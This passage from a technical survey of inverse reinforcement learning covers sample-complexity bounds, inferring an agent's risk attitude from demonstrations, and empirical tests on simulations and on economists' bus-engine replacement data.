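with probability at least 1 − δ. Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of transitions recorded at home and in the new environment, and N₁ and N₂ count the combinations of candidate functions, which must include the correct ones. M₁ and M₂ grow with the horizon and with gaps in coverage. The bound treats the demonstrator's policy as known, and an appendix extends the analysis to an estimated policy.

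The left-hand side is a squared error, so halving the error in the Q-values takes 16 times as much data from both environments, compared with four times for an ordinary average. The constants are also large. Reducing the second term to 1 takes about 80 billion transitions with values up to 10, a discount factor of 0.9, reference rewards up to 1, a coverage constant of 2, N₂ of a million and δ = 0.05.

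The two-stage method has a bound with the same dependence on m₁ and m₂ but different constants. Hao and colleagues do not claim that the joint method is better in every finite sample, because the joint method has to solve a larger problem.

They tested both methods in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight treatments. The data were 2,500 demonstrated episodes in the original environment and 25,000 ordinary episodes in the new one, each 20 steps long. At the lowest temperature tested, the joint method reduced the mean squared error in state values from 83.4 to 6.7, but the resulting policy's shortfall from the best achievable return only fell from 0.171 to 0.168.

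## Learning an agent's attitude to risk

A demonstrator that gives up average return may be making a mistake, or it may dislike risk. The methods described so far treat every such loss as suboptimal, so they can infer the wrong reward from a cautious demonstrator. Lazzati and Metelli instead assume that the observer knows the reward and must learn the demonstrator's attitude to risk. A continuous, increasing utility function U represents this attitude, and the demonstrator chooses the policy with the highest average of U(G), where G is the total reward over H steps.

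Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so G lies between 0 and H. The conditions U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H fix the scale of U. The agent is risk-neutral if U is a straight line, risk-averse if U flattens as G grows, and risk-seeking if U steepens. When nothing in the environment is random, every increasing U leads to the same choice, so demonstrations contain no information about U.

### Why past earnings matter

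Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the problem with an agent that can take €50 for certain or a risky action that pays either €150 or nothing. They expect most people to play safe if they arrive with nothing and to take the risk if they arrive with €1,000. Suppose the risky action pays out half the time and U is the square root, leaving its scale aside:

| Earned so far | Average utility, safe | Average utility, risky |
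|---|---|---|
| €0 | √50 ≈ 7.07 | ½√150 ≈ 6.12 |
| €1,000 | √1,050 ≈ 32.40 | ½√1,000 + ½√1,150 ≈ 32.77 |

The agent is in the same state with the same options both times, but its best choice depends on what it has already earned. An observer who records only states and actions would see it choose a different action each time. If the observer made the usual assumption that the demonstrator is optimal and risk-neutral, they would conclude that both actions have the same value, although the risky one pays €25 more on average.

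A policy that ignores past earnings can be worse than one that uses them. Lazzati and Metelli construct a four-step problem where the best policy that ignores past earnings has an average utility 0.5 below the optimum.

Ordinary planning methods work again if the state includes the reward collected so far. In this enlarged problem, a state is a pair (s, y), where y is that reward, and taking action a in state s changes y to y + r(s, a). The agent receives nothing until the last step, when it receives the utility U of its total reward. Standard backward induction can find the best policy for this problem, and that policy is also best for the original agent. Lazzati and Metelli take this construction from Bäuerle and Rieder (2014).

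The drawback is that the number of possible values of y can grow exponentially with the horizon, because every history may have a different total. Rounding each reward to a multiple of a small number ε₀ leaves about H/ε₀ totals. With H = 5 and ε₀ = 0.1, there are about 50 totals for each original state.

### What one environment reveals

Even complete knowledge of the demonstrator's policy leaves U partly undetermined. In one of Lazzati and Metelli's examples, H = 2 and the agent makes a single choice between two actions with these probabilities:

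| Total return | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.35 | 1.40 |

The demonstrator takes the first action, so it isn't risk-neutral. Since U(2) = 2, its choice is optimal exactly when

U(1.5) ≤ ⅔ × (1 + U(1)).

So U must steepen somewhere between 1 and 2. The choice doesn't constrain U between 0 and 1, and U(1) can be any number between 0 and 2. For example, one compatible utility has U(1) = 0.2 and U(1.5) = 0.5, and another has U(1) = 1.5 and U(1.5) = 1.6.

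Suppose the observer wants to predict whether the agent will choose a certain return of 1 or a fair coin toss between returns of 0 and 2. The toss has an average utility of 1, so an agent with the first utility chooses the toss and an agent with the second chooses the certain return. Lazzati and Metelli prove that such differences in choice can arise when only the transition probabilities change, and when only the rewards change.

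The two utilities also assess behaviour differently. A policy that always returns 1 scores 0.2 under the first and 1.5 under the second.

Imitation can fail even when the environment stays the same. In another of their examples, the demonstrator chooses a guaranteed return of 0.5 over a 9 per cent chance of 1. One utility compatible with this choice has U(0.5) = 0.1 and U(1) = 0.1/0.09, which makes the two options equally good. Another has U(0.5) = 1.099 and U(1) = 1.1, which makes the gamble worth only 0.099. A learner that adopts the first utility may gamble. If the second is the true one, the learner then loses 1 in average utility, on a scale from 0 to 2.

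### Finding the points of indifference

Demonstrations from many environments can remove this ambiguity. Lazzati and Metelli prove that with at least three states, two actions and two steps, knowing the demonstrator's optimal policies in all possible environments is enough to determine U fully. When an environment has several optimal policies, the observer has to see all of them.

Their proof uses a standard method for measuring risk preferences. The observer offers the agent a certain return or a gamble between a lower and a higher one, and varies the probability q of the higher return until the agent is indifferent. Three such experiments give

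U(1.5) = q₁H + (1 − q₁)U(1)

U(1) = q₂U(1.5) + (1 − q₂)U(0.5)

U(0.5) = q₃U(1).

If H = 5 and the agent is indifferent at q₁ = 0.182, q₂ = 0.566 and q₃ = 0.707, then U(1) is about 2.24, as it is for U(G) = √(5G). Once U(1) is known, one more experiment gives U at any other return. No reward function here allows the simpler experiment, a direct gamble between 0 and H, because both outcomes begin with the same action and therefore the same first reward.

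The theorem assumes an infinite number of environments, but an observer who can design them needs far fewer for an approximate answer. Each choice shows whether q is above or below the point of indifference, so the observer can halve the remaining range each time and locate that point to within about 0.001 after ten choices. If someone else chose the environments, there may be none with q near that point.

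### Testing a candidate utility

CATY-UL tests whether a proposed U explains demonstrations from N environments. The observer has n trajectories from each environment and simulator access to its transitions, with m samples from each. The algorithm adapts the compatibility gap for rewards to utilities:

1. Choose a grid of returns with spacing ε₀, round the rewards to it, and keep only the values of U at the grid points.
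2. Compute the return of each recorded trajectory and divide its weight between the two nearest grid points. With a spacing of 0.1, a return of 2.53 gives 0.7 of its weight to 2.5 and 0.3 to 2.6. The result is an estimate of the demonstrator's return distribution, and averaging U over it estimates the demonstrator's average utility.
3. Estimate the transition probabilities from the simulator samples and plan in the enlarged problem to find the highest average utility that any policy could achieve.
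4. Subtract the second step's result from the third's, add up the differences over all N environments, and accept U if the total is at most a threshold Δ.

In the example with two actions, a straight-line utility has a gap of 1.40 − 1.35 = 0.05. The utility with U(1) = 1.5 and U(1.5) = 1.6 has a gap of zero, because under it the first action is worth 1.60 and the second 1.58.

The guarantee has the same form as CATY-IRL's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm misclassifies only candidates whose total gap is within ε of the threshold Δ. Every candidate must be L-Lipschitz, which means that the slope of U never exceeds L, but L affects the bounds for a single candidate only through a logarithm. The table gives the sample sizes for each environment without constants and logarithms, and evaluates them for N = 1, H = 5, L = 1, ε = 0.5, S = 10 and A = 4:

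| Candidates | Demonstrations, n | Environment samples, m |
|---|---|---|
| One | N²H²/ε² (100) | N²SAH⁴/ε² (100,000) |
| A whole class | N⁴H⁴L²/ε⁴ (10,000) | N²S²AH⁵/ε² (5 million) |

When L = 1, the class contains only the risk-neutral agent, because a function that rises from 0 to H over a distance of H with a slope of at most 1 must be a straight line. L = 2 allows some curvature and raises the figure from 10,000 to 40,000. The square root isn't in the class for any L, because its slope is infinite at zero.

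The factor N² arises because ε limits the total error over all environments, so each gap has to be accurate to within ε/N. If the observer instead allows a fixed error per environment, the powers of N disappear from all four bounds.

### Why the number of states drops out

The observer knows the reward, so it can reduce each trajectory to its return G. For one candidate utility U, it needs the demonstrations only to estimate the average of U(G). Since U(G) lies between 0 and H, Hoeffding's inequality gives the H²/ε² dependence. S and A appear only in m, because finding the best policy requires knowledge of the whole environment.

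The figure of 100 is optimistic because it leaves out the constants. Lazzati and Metelli's proof allows a third of ε and half of δ for this estimate. With δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality then gives about 2,000 trajectories.

For a whole class of candidates, the proof treats the value of U at each grid point as a separate unknown. The number of candidates to cover then grows exponentially with the number of grid points, and n grows with its logarithm, so

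n ≈ H²/ε² × H/ε₀.

The spacing ε₀ must be very small because the proof bounds the rounding error in the average utility by L√(2Hε₀). To keep this error within ε/6 when N = 1, the proof sets ε₀ = ε²/(72HL²). Substituting this into the formula for n doubles the exponent of ε and gives 72H⁴L²/ε⁴. In the example, the grid has 7,200 points, and including the factor of 72 raises the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 720,000.

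A later result suggests that fewer demonstrations are enough. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that about H²/ε² trajectories are enough to estimate a return distribution to within a Wasserstein distance of ε. This distance is the area between the true and estimated cumulative probability curves. If it is w, the average of any L-Lipschitz utility is off by at most Lw, so about H²L²/ε² trajectories are enough for the whole class at once. That is 100 trajectories for L = 1 and 400 for L = 2. Rounding adds little error because it moves each return by less than one grid step. The fourth power of ε in the earlier bound therefore comes from the proof rather than the difficulty of the problem.

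Small gaps are a more lasting problem. In the example with two actions, the risk-neutral candidate has a gap of 0.05. To reject it while still accepting every candidate with a gap of zero, the observer needs ε below 0.025. For one candidate and H = 2, H²/ε² then exceeds 6,400. An observer that knows the transition probabilities and trusts the demonstrator to be exactly optimal can reject this candidate after seeing the first action once, because a risk-neutral agent would never take it. CATY-UL can't do this because it uses only the demonstrator's returns, not its actions.

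### Computing one compatible utility

An observer without a candidate in mind can use TRACTOR-UL, which searches for a utility with a small total gap. It starts with any increasing utility on the grid and repeats these steps:

1. Find the best policy for the current utility in each environment, using the enlarged problem and the estimated transition probabilities.
2. Simulate that policy and record how often each return occurs.
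3. Lower U at returns that the simulated policy reaches more often than the demonstrator does, and raise it at returns that the demonstrator reaches more often.
4. Replace the result with the nearest utility that is increasing and L-Lipschitz and runs from 0 to H.

The algorithm outputs the average of the utilities from all the rounds. For example, suppose it starts with a straight line in the problem with two actions. The best policy takes the second action, which gives a return of 1.5 with probability 0.8, while the demonstrator gets that return with probability 0.5. With a step size of 0.5, U(1.5) falls by 0.15 to 1.35. U(1) rises by 0.1 to 1.1, and the fourth step sets U(2) back to 2. The condition for compatibility is now U(1.5) ≤ 1.4, which 1.35 satisfies, so one round is enough here.

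The algorithm needs on the order of N⁴H⁴L²/ε⁴ rounds, or 10,000 for the values in the table. These rounds take computing time but no further data. If the observer has as many demonstrations and environment samples as CATY-UL needs for a whole class, and the true utility is L-Lipschitz, the output has a total gap of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem assumes the fourth step is exact, but in practice a numerical solver approximates it.

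The output may still be far from the true utility. When Lazzati and Metelli ran TRACTOR-UL on people's answers from a single environment, it converged fastest with very large steps. For one participant, a step size of 100 worked best. They attribute this partly to the large number of utilities compatible with the answers. In simulations with several environments, where fewer utilities fit, the best step size could be much smaller.

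### Fifteen participants

Lazzati and Metelli gave 15 members of their lab a full description of a five-step problem with monetary rewards and asked what they would do in each state, at each step and for each amount already earned. Ten gave answers that depended on past earnings.

The participants were colleagues, but even if they had been a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of people who choose this way would be about 38 to 88 per cent. The questionnaire also lists past earnings in every question, which may encourage people to consider them, and a single careless answer can make a policy depend on past earnings. The study therefore gives some evidence that policies based only on the current state miss something in how people say they would choose, but it can't show how common this is.

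The study is weaker evidence for the model itself, because other theories also predict that past earnings matter. Someone who gambles to recover a loss may be judging outcomes against a reference point instead of maximising the average of a fixed U. The study also doesn't test the bounds on n, since the participants described their complete policies and the observer didn't have to estimate them from trajectories.

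### Other models of risk

Earlier work on risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning mostly described risk attitudes in other ways. Majumdar and colleagues (2017) used coherent risk measures. An agent with such a measure considers a set of probability distributions, called the risk envelope, and judges each option by its average cost under the worst of them. For example, if a driver accepts a sure cost of 6 to avoid a fair coin toss between costs of 0 and 10, the envelope must include a probability of at least 0.6 for the bad outcome. Each observed choice therefore reveals part of the envelope's boundary.

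Singh, Lacotte and colleagues extended this approach in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017) to infer the cost function as well as the risk measure. They report that their method captured drivers' behaviour more accurately than a risk-neutral model, especially when a collision was possible.

Many demonstrations are redundant because they reveal a part of the boundary that the observer already knows. In *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) choose disturbances that are likely to reveal an unknown part. This made learning faster and less variable in their experiments.

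These methods use an environment in which the same random events affect every state and action at a given stage, which is more restrictive than an MDP. A coherent risk measure also can't explain the €1,000 example if the agent applies it only to future rewards. Adding a guaranteed amount to both options shifts their values equally, so the agent would make the same choice however much it had already earned.

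Ratliff and Mazumdar's *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses MDPs. It models the agent with prospect theory, which treats gains and losses differently, and assumes softmax choices. It then uses a gradient method to recover the parameters that describe the agent's risk preferences. The agent's choice probabilities depend on the current state but not on past earnings.

Learning takes more observations when the agent's choices are noisy. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents an algorithm for learning risk preferences that reweight the probabilities of outcomes, such as concern for the average of the worst 10 per cent of losses. In one simulation, the agent made its preferred choice 60 per cent of the time, and the algorithm provisionally identified the agent's preference after about 100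 rounds.

This number is plausible. When two candidate preferences predict opposite choices, one round has a divergence of 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ 0.08. A hundred such rounds typically favour the true candidate by more than 3,000 to 1. If the candidates disagree in only half the rounds, the odds fall to about 60 to 1.

The algorithm can also converge on a wrong answer. In another simulation, the true preference wasn't on the list of candidates, and the probability assigned to a similar one rose to 1.

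### When the reward is also unknown

Lazzati and Metelli leave the problem of learning U and the reward together for future work. A single choice isn't enough to distinguish the effect of U from that of the reward. An agent that turns down a fair coin toss between 0 and 9 for a certain 4 may have U(G) = √G, or it may be risk-neutral and value the prizes 0, 9 and 4 at 0, 3 and 2.

The two agents can choose differently once they have past earnings. If each already has 100, the square root gives the certain prize a utility of √104 ≈ 10.20 and the toss an average utility of ½√100 + ½√109 ≈ 10.22, so the first agent now takes the toss, while the second still refuses it. To tell the two explanations apart, the observer therefore needs demonstrations in which rewards accumulate and the agent makes similar risky choices at different totals.

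The enlarged state is hard to use in this problem because the observer doesn't know the reward and so can't compute how much of it the agent has collected. The state would have to contain the whole history of states and actions instead.

It is possible to imitate a risk-sensitive agent without learning either function, by matching its return distribution. If the learner's return distribution is within ε of the demonstrator's in Wasserstein distance, their average utilities differ by at most Lε for every L-Lipschitz U. In *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, Lazzati and Metelli prove the following bounds on the number of demonstrations. The last column uses S = 10, A = 4, H = 5 and ε = 0.5, again without constants and logarithms:

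| What the learner knows | Demonstrations | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and transition probabilities | H²/ε² | 100 |
| Transition probabilities only | SAH³/ε² | 20,000 |
| Reward only | SAH⁶/ε³ | 5 million |

In the last case, the algorithm copies the demonstrator's actions for each state and rounded total. This takes more data because it needs demonstrations at many combinations of state and total. In simulations with 300 states, five actions and five steps, its average error was still 0.166 after 10,000 trajectories. The estimate of the return distribution used in the first case had an error of 0.043 after 300 trajectories, and the resulting policy's error is at most about twice that.

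When the reward is unknown, the learner has to find a policy that matches the agent's return distribution under every possible reward at once. The bound of SAH³/ε² shows that the demonstrations contain enough information for this, but no practical algorithm for finding the policy exists yet. Such a policy would reproduce the agent's risk-taking in the same environment but would not predict its choices in a new one.

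## Tests on simulated agents and recorded human decisions

In a simulation, the experimenter chooses the demonstrator's reward and can measure how far an estimate is from it. Simulations can therefore show whether errors shrink as the theorems predict, and how much data a method needs on problems not designed to be hard. Records of human decisions don't include the true reward, so economists who study them report standard errors instead.

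### Success rates on small problems

Komanduru and Honorio compared five methods on problems with seven states and a margin β of about 0.0032: their own support vector machine, Ng and Russell's linear programme, a multiplicative-weights method like Syed and Schapire's, a Bayesian method, and a method that models the reward as a smooth random function. They counted a method as successful if its estimated reward made the demonstrator's policy optimal. This puts the multiplicative-weights method at a disadvantage, because it guarantees only a good return.

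All five methods failed in most trials near or below the lower bound of about 370 transitions. Another test used a wider margin of 0.0056 and included only the support vector machine and the linear programme. The problems had five states according to the paper's text and seven according to its graph caption, but the lower bound is about 115 transitions either way. Both methods again failed in most trials near that sample size. In theory, the wider margin should cut the number of samples needed to about a third. The tests can't confirm this, because they cover only two margins and the number of states may also have changed between them.

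For the seven-state problems with the smaller margin, the support vector machine's rate is about 50,000 times the lower bound. The method nearly always succeeded when the number of samples exceeded this rate, so the full theorem overstates how many are needed. In the five-state case, its bound is about 90 times higher than the rate.

All these tests used γ = 0.1, so a reward two steps away counts for one per cent of an immediate one. If each action can lead to five states and the margin stays the same, raising γ to 0.9 multiplies the number of demonstrations the theorem requires by about 70,000. The tests don't show whether the number actually needed grows nearly as much.

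### Exploring with and without a simulator

*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* measures error by normalised regret, which is the learned policy's loss in return divided by the difference between the best and worst policies' returns. The table shows the average number of samples, over 50 runs, needed to bring normalised regret below 0.4. TRAVEL is the 2021 method of Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, which uses a simulator and chooses what to sample.

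| Environment | Uniform sampling, with simulator | TRAVEL, with simulator | Random exploration | AceIRL Greedy | AceIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Paths | 1,900 | 1,560 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 |
| Double Chain | 1,980 | 1,120 | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 |
| Random MDPs | 22 | 27 | 22 | 23 | 21 |
| Chain | 78 | 76 | 161 | 153 | 142 |
| Gridworld | 43 | 35 | 45 | 46 | 48 |

Four Paths is a version of the junction with the carrot and the treasure. It has four chains of states with random transition probabilities, and a goal on one of them has reward 1. In Four Paths and Double Chain, AceIRL needed nearly six times as many samples as uniform sampling with a simulator, although the two methods have the same worst-case upper bound on samples. In the random MDPs and the gridworld, where AceIRL updated its plan after every run, the choice of exploration strategy hardly mattered.

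The results support the prediction that AceIRL loses its advantage when it explores in large batches. The figures for Four Paths and Double Chain are for batches of 50 runs. With batches of 200, AceIRL needed 16,160 samples in Four Paths, compared with 17,840 for random exploration. The standard errors are about 2,000 each, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

The Four Paths results can be roughly compared with the worst-case bound. With batches of 100 and 200 runs, TRAVEL needed exactly 2,000 and 4,000 samples in every trial, which suggests that each run has 20 steps (H = 20) and that one batch was always enough. The environment must have at least five states and four actions, and 0.4 of the largest conceivable return gives ε = 8. With these values, H⁵SA/ε² is a million samples before constants and logarithms, over 90 times what AceIRL used. Part of the difference is that the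 theorem covers every feasible reward with high probability, while the simulation measured the average for one reward.

### Reward error as demonstrations increase

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) measures how close the estimated reward is to the true one, which neither of these tests does. It uses a softmax demonstrator. Its method, GenPQR, estimates the demonstrator's policy, then uses regression to compute Q-values, and then works out the reward. To get a unique answer, it assumes that the reward of one "anchor" action is known, here zero in every state. An older method, DeepPQR, does part of its calculation using only the steps where the demonstrator took the anchor action.

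The simulated environment has five continuous state variables, five actions and γ = 0.9, and each trajectory has ten steps. The table gives the mean squared error of the reward, averaged over 100 runs:

| Trajectories | Anchor action | DeepPQR | GenPQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Rare (16 per cent of choices) | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | Rare | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | Common | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 2,500 | Common (25 per cent of choices) | 0.70 | 0.60 |

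GenPQR's mean squared error fell only from 0.91 to 0.76 when the number of trajectories rose from 200 to 1,000. If sampling were the only source of error, the error would shrink roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of trajectories, and would have fallen to about 0.18. If the error is instead a constant plus a part proportional to 1/n, the constant is about 0.72, so more demonstrations could remove only about a fifth of the error at 200 trajectories.

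This doesn't contradict the theorem for GenPQR, because the theorem's bound also contains terms that don't depend on n. One is proportional to γᴷ, where K is the number of regression rounds. With γ = 0.9 and the eight rounds used in the simulations, γᴷ is 0.43, so a large part of the initial error may have remained. Another source of error is the policy estimate, which came from an adversarial method called AIRL. In the test with 1,000 trajectories and a common anchor, this estimate had an average negative log-likelihood of 1.608 on new choices, almost the same as the 1.609 (ln 5) obtained by guessing evenly among five actions.

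Replacing AIRL with behavioural cloning reduced GenPQR's reward error from 0.63 to 0.37 with the same 1,000 trajectories. Increasing the number of trajectories from 1,000 to 2,500 gave a much smaller improvement in the table.

In a problem with 20 actions, GenPQR's error was 0.44 with 2,500 demonstrated trajectories. Adding 5,000 trajectories that recorded states and noisy rewards, but no actions, reduced the error to 0.21. The error was still 0.10 when the method received the true policy and the true average reward in each state.

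These simulations use neural networks, so they don't test the 1/n rate that *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves for linear rewards. That paper presents no experiments, and its conclusion calls for empirical work. A direct test would use deterministic dynamics and a reward with d unknown weights. Doubling the demonstrations should then halve the error in the learned distribution of trajectories. (Kim and colleagues' grid experiment varied the number of demonstrators but kept 100 trajectories for each, so it doesn't test this rate either.)

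### Bus engines and dynamic discrete choice

Economists call the same inference problem dynamic discrete choice. In their models, the agent's payoff in each period includes random shocks that the analyst can't see, such as whether a mechanic is available. The agent always takes the best action given these shocks. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, the analyst sees choices that follow the softmax formula, so the mathematics is the same as for a softmax demonstrator.

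The standard example is Rust's 1987 study of how Harold Zurcher decided when to replace bus engines. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, describe Rust's method as maximum likelihood estimation that runs dynamic programming for each candidate reward. The method solves the agent's planning problem under that reward, computes how likely the recorded choices would be, and adjusts the reward. This becomes impractical with many states, because every adjustment requires solving the planning problem again.

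Rust's model also needs a normalisation, since shaping leaves softmax choices unchanged. It fixes the reward of one action at zero, like GenPQR's anchor.

In 1993, Hotz and Miller found a way to avoid the repeated planning. Under the softmax formula with λ = 1, the probability of action a in state s is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), so

V(s) = Q(s, a) − ln P(a|s).

Here V(s) includes the average benefit of choosing after seeing the shocks. The observer can estimate P(a|s) by counting choices, then use the estimate to compute the differences between Q-values without planning.

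Suppose each engine is either new or worn. Every month, the manager replaces 1 per cent of the new engines and 20 per cent of the worn ones. A new engine becomes worn with probability 0.1 if kept, a worn engine stays worn until someone replaces it, and γ = 0.9. Set the reward for replacing an engine to zero. Replacement always leads to a new engine, so

V(new) = 0.9 × V(new) − ln 0.01, which gives V(new) = 46.05

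V(worn) = 0.9 × 46.05 − ln 0.2 = 43.06.

The reward for keeping a worn engine is V(worn) + ln 0.8 − 0.9 × V(worn), or about 4.08. The same calculation gives 4.86 for keeping a new one. Under this normalisation, replacing an engine costs 4.86 more than running a new one for a month, and running a worn engine costs 0.78 more than running a new one. These figures are in units of the softmax temperature, because choices alone don't determine the scale of the reward.

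With two states, the planning problem would be easy even without the shortcut. The shortcut is useful when there are thousands of states, although the observer still has to estimate the transition probabilities.

### What a standard error measures

A standard error is the estimated standard deviation of an estimate across repeated samples. With many observations, 95 per cent of samples usually give an estimate within about two standard errors of the value it would converge to.

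Suppose the records cover 1,000 months with new engines and 1,000 with worn ones, and the observer knows γ and the transition probabilities. The standard errors of the two replacement rates are then 0.3 and 1.3 percentage points. With these errors, the formulas give a replacement cost of 4.86 (standard error 0.35) and an extra running cost of 0.78 (standard error 0.07). Nearly all the uncertainty about the replacement cost arises because the manager rarely replaced a new engine, doing so only about ten times in the 1,000 months.

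Standard errors require much less data than Hoeffding's inequality because they use the variance observed in the data. To guarantee the same 95 per cent ranges for the two replacement rates, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 48,000 months for new engines and 3,000 for worn ones, instead of 1,000 each. But standard errors rely on a large-sample approximation, which is rough with only ten replacements. There is also no general rule for how many observations are enough.

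A small standard error also says nothing about whether the normalisation is right. If the observer sets the reward for keeping an engine to zero instead, the same choices imply different rewards:

| | Replacement is zero | Keeping is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a new engine | 4.86 | 0 |
| Keep a worn engine | 4.08 | 0 |
| Replace a new engine | 0 | −4.49 |
| Replace a worn engine | 0 | −0.38 |

Both columns predict the recorded replacement rates exactly, but their predictions differ if new engines start wearing out with probability 0.5 a month instead of 0.1. The manager would then replace only 5 per cent of worn engines each month under the left-hand column, because a new engine no longer lasts long enough to repay its cost, and 29 per cent under the right-hand column. More months of the original data would shrink the standard errors in both columns but would not bring these predictions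 closer together.

### Standard errors for flexible models

Classical methods in economics usually assume a formula for the reward with a few unknown parameters. If the formula is wrong, the estimate is biased, and the standard errors don't account for that bias. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) drop the formula and estimate the policy and the transitions with flexible methods such as neural networks.

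The errors of flexible methods often shrink more slowly than 1/√n. Van der Laan and colleagues add a correction that removes the main effect of these errors on the quantity of interest, such as the value of a replacement policy. The error in that quantity then shrinks as 1/√n and approaches a normal distribution, which gives valid confidence intervals in large samples. Their estimators are also efficient, meaning that no other regular estimator has a smaller large-sample variance under the same assumptions.

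These results require a softmax demonstrator, a known discount factor and a positive lower limit on the probability of every action. They also require the flexible estimates to converge fast enough. Unlike a PAC guarantee, they don't give an n that is enough for a given ε and δ.

Van der Laan and colleagues also show that some questions can be answered without a normalisation. An observer can use ln P(a|s) as the reward and still get the right difference in value between any two policies in the original environment. In the bus example, starting with a new engine, never replacing it is better than replacing it every month by 44.9. The difference is the same whether the reward is either column of the table or ln P(a|s).

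Kang and colleagues address problems with too many states for Rust's method. Their algorithm, GLADIUS, simultaneously fits the recorded choices and the anchor action's Bellman equation, which links that action's value to the value of the next state. It never estimates the transition probabilities. They state that the error of its estimated Q-function shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of recorded transitions, provided that the chosen function class contains the true Q-function and the optimisation meets some technical conditions.

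An algorithm that skips the transition probabilities has to use the value of a single recorded next state as a noisy substitute for the average next value. If keeping an engine is the anchor action, the squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation would average 0.09 for a new engine even with exactly correct values, because the engine sometimes wears out and sometimes doesn't. Minimising this squared difference would therefore distort the values, and more data would not correct the distortion. GLADIUS estimates the average next value separately and subtracts the part of the squared difference due to chance. Kang and colleagues report that it matched or outperformed existing methods in simulations of the bus problem, including a version with a very large number of states.

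### Predictions without a true reward

Inverse reinforcement learning has also worked on human data at a much larger scale. Kang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Barnes and colleagues that applied it in Google Maps and significantly improved route recommendations worldwide. Such a study can compare recommended routes with the ones drivers take, but it can't measure how far the estimated reward is from the drivers' true reward, because no dataset contains the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli's study of 15 participants' attitudes to risk had the same limitation.

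Good predictions are weak evidence that the reward is right. Kang and colleagues note that methods like those used in Google Maps, which match how often people visit each state and take each action, can produce Q-values that don't satisfy the Bellman equation. Calculating a reward from those Q-values is invalid, even if the routes are good.

The GenPQR simulations show that methods with equal predictive accuracy can differ widely in how well they recover the reward. Two versions of the method used the same cloned policy, so both scored 1.546 when predicting new choices. The version that calculated Q-values with a neural network had a reward error of 0.37, while the one that used decision trees had an error of 1.07. With human data, the true reward is unknown, so an observer could compare only the prediction scores, which would be identical.

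Field data can still rule out some rewards if the environment changes. If bus engines began wearing out faster, the manager's new replacement rate would show whether 5 or 29 per cent was the better prediction. A correct prediction would support the reward and the assumptions about the manager together, but other rewards could lead to the same prediction.

Separate measurements can also help estimate an agent's utility. For example, an invoice shows the price of a replacement engine, and hospital records may show how patients fared under standard care. The simulation with separately recorded rewards shows how useful such data can be, but it relied on the measurements being correct on average. An invoice leaves out the inconvenience of taking a bus off the road, which the manager may also care about.
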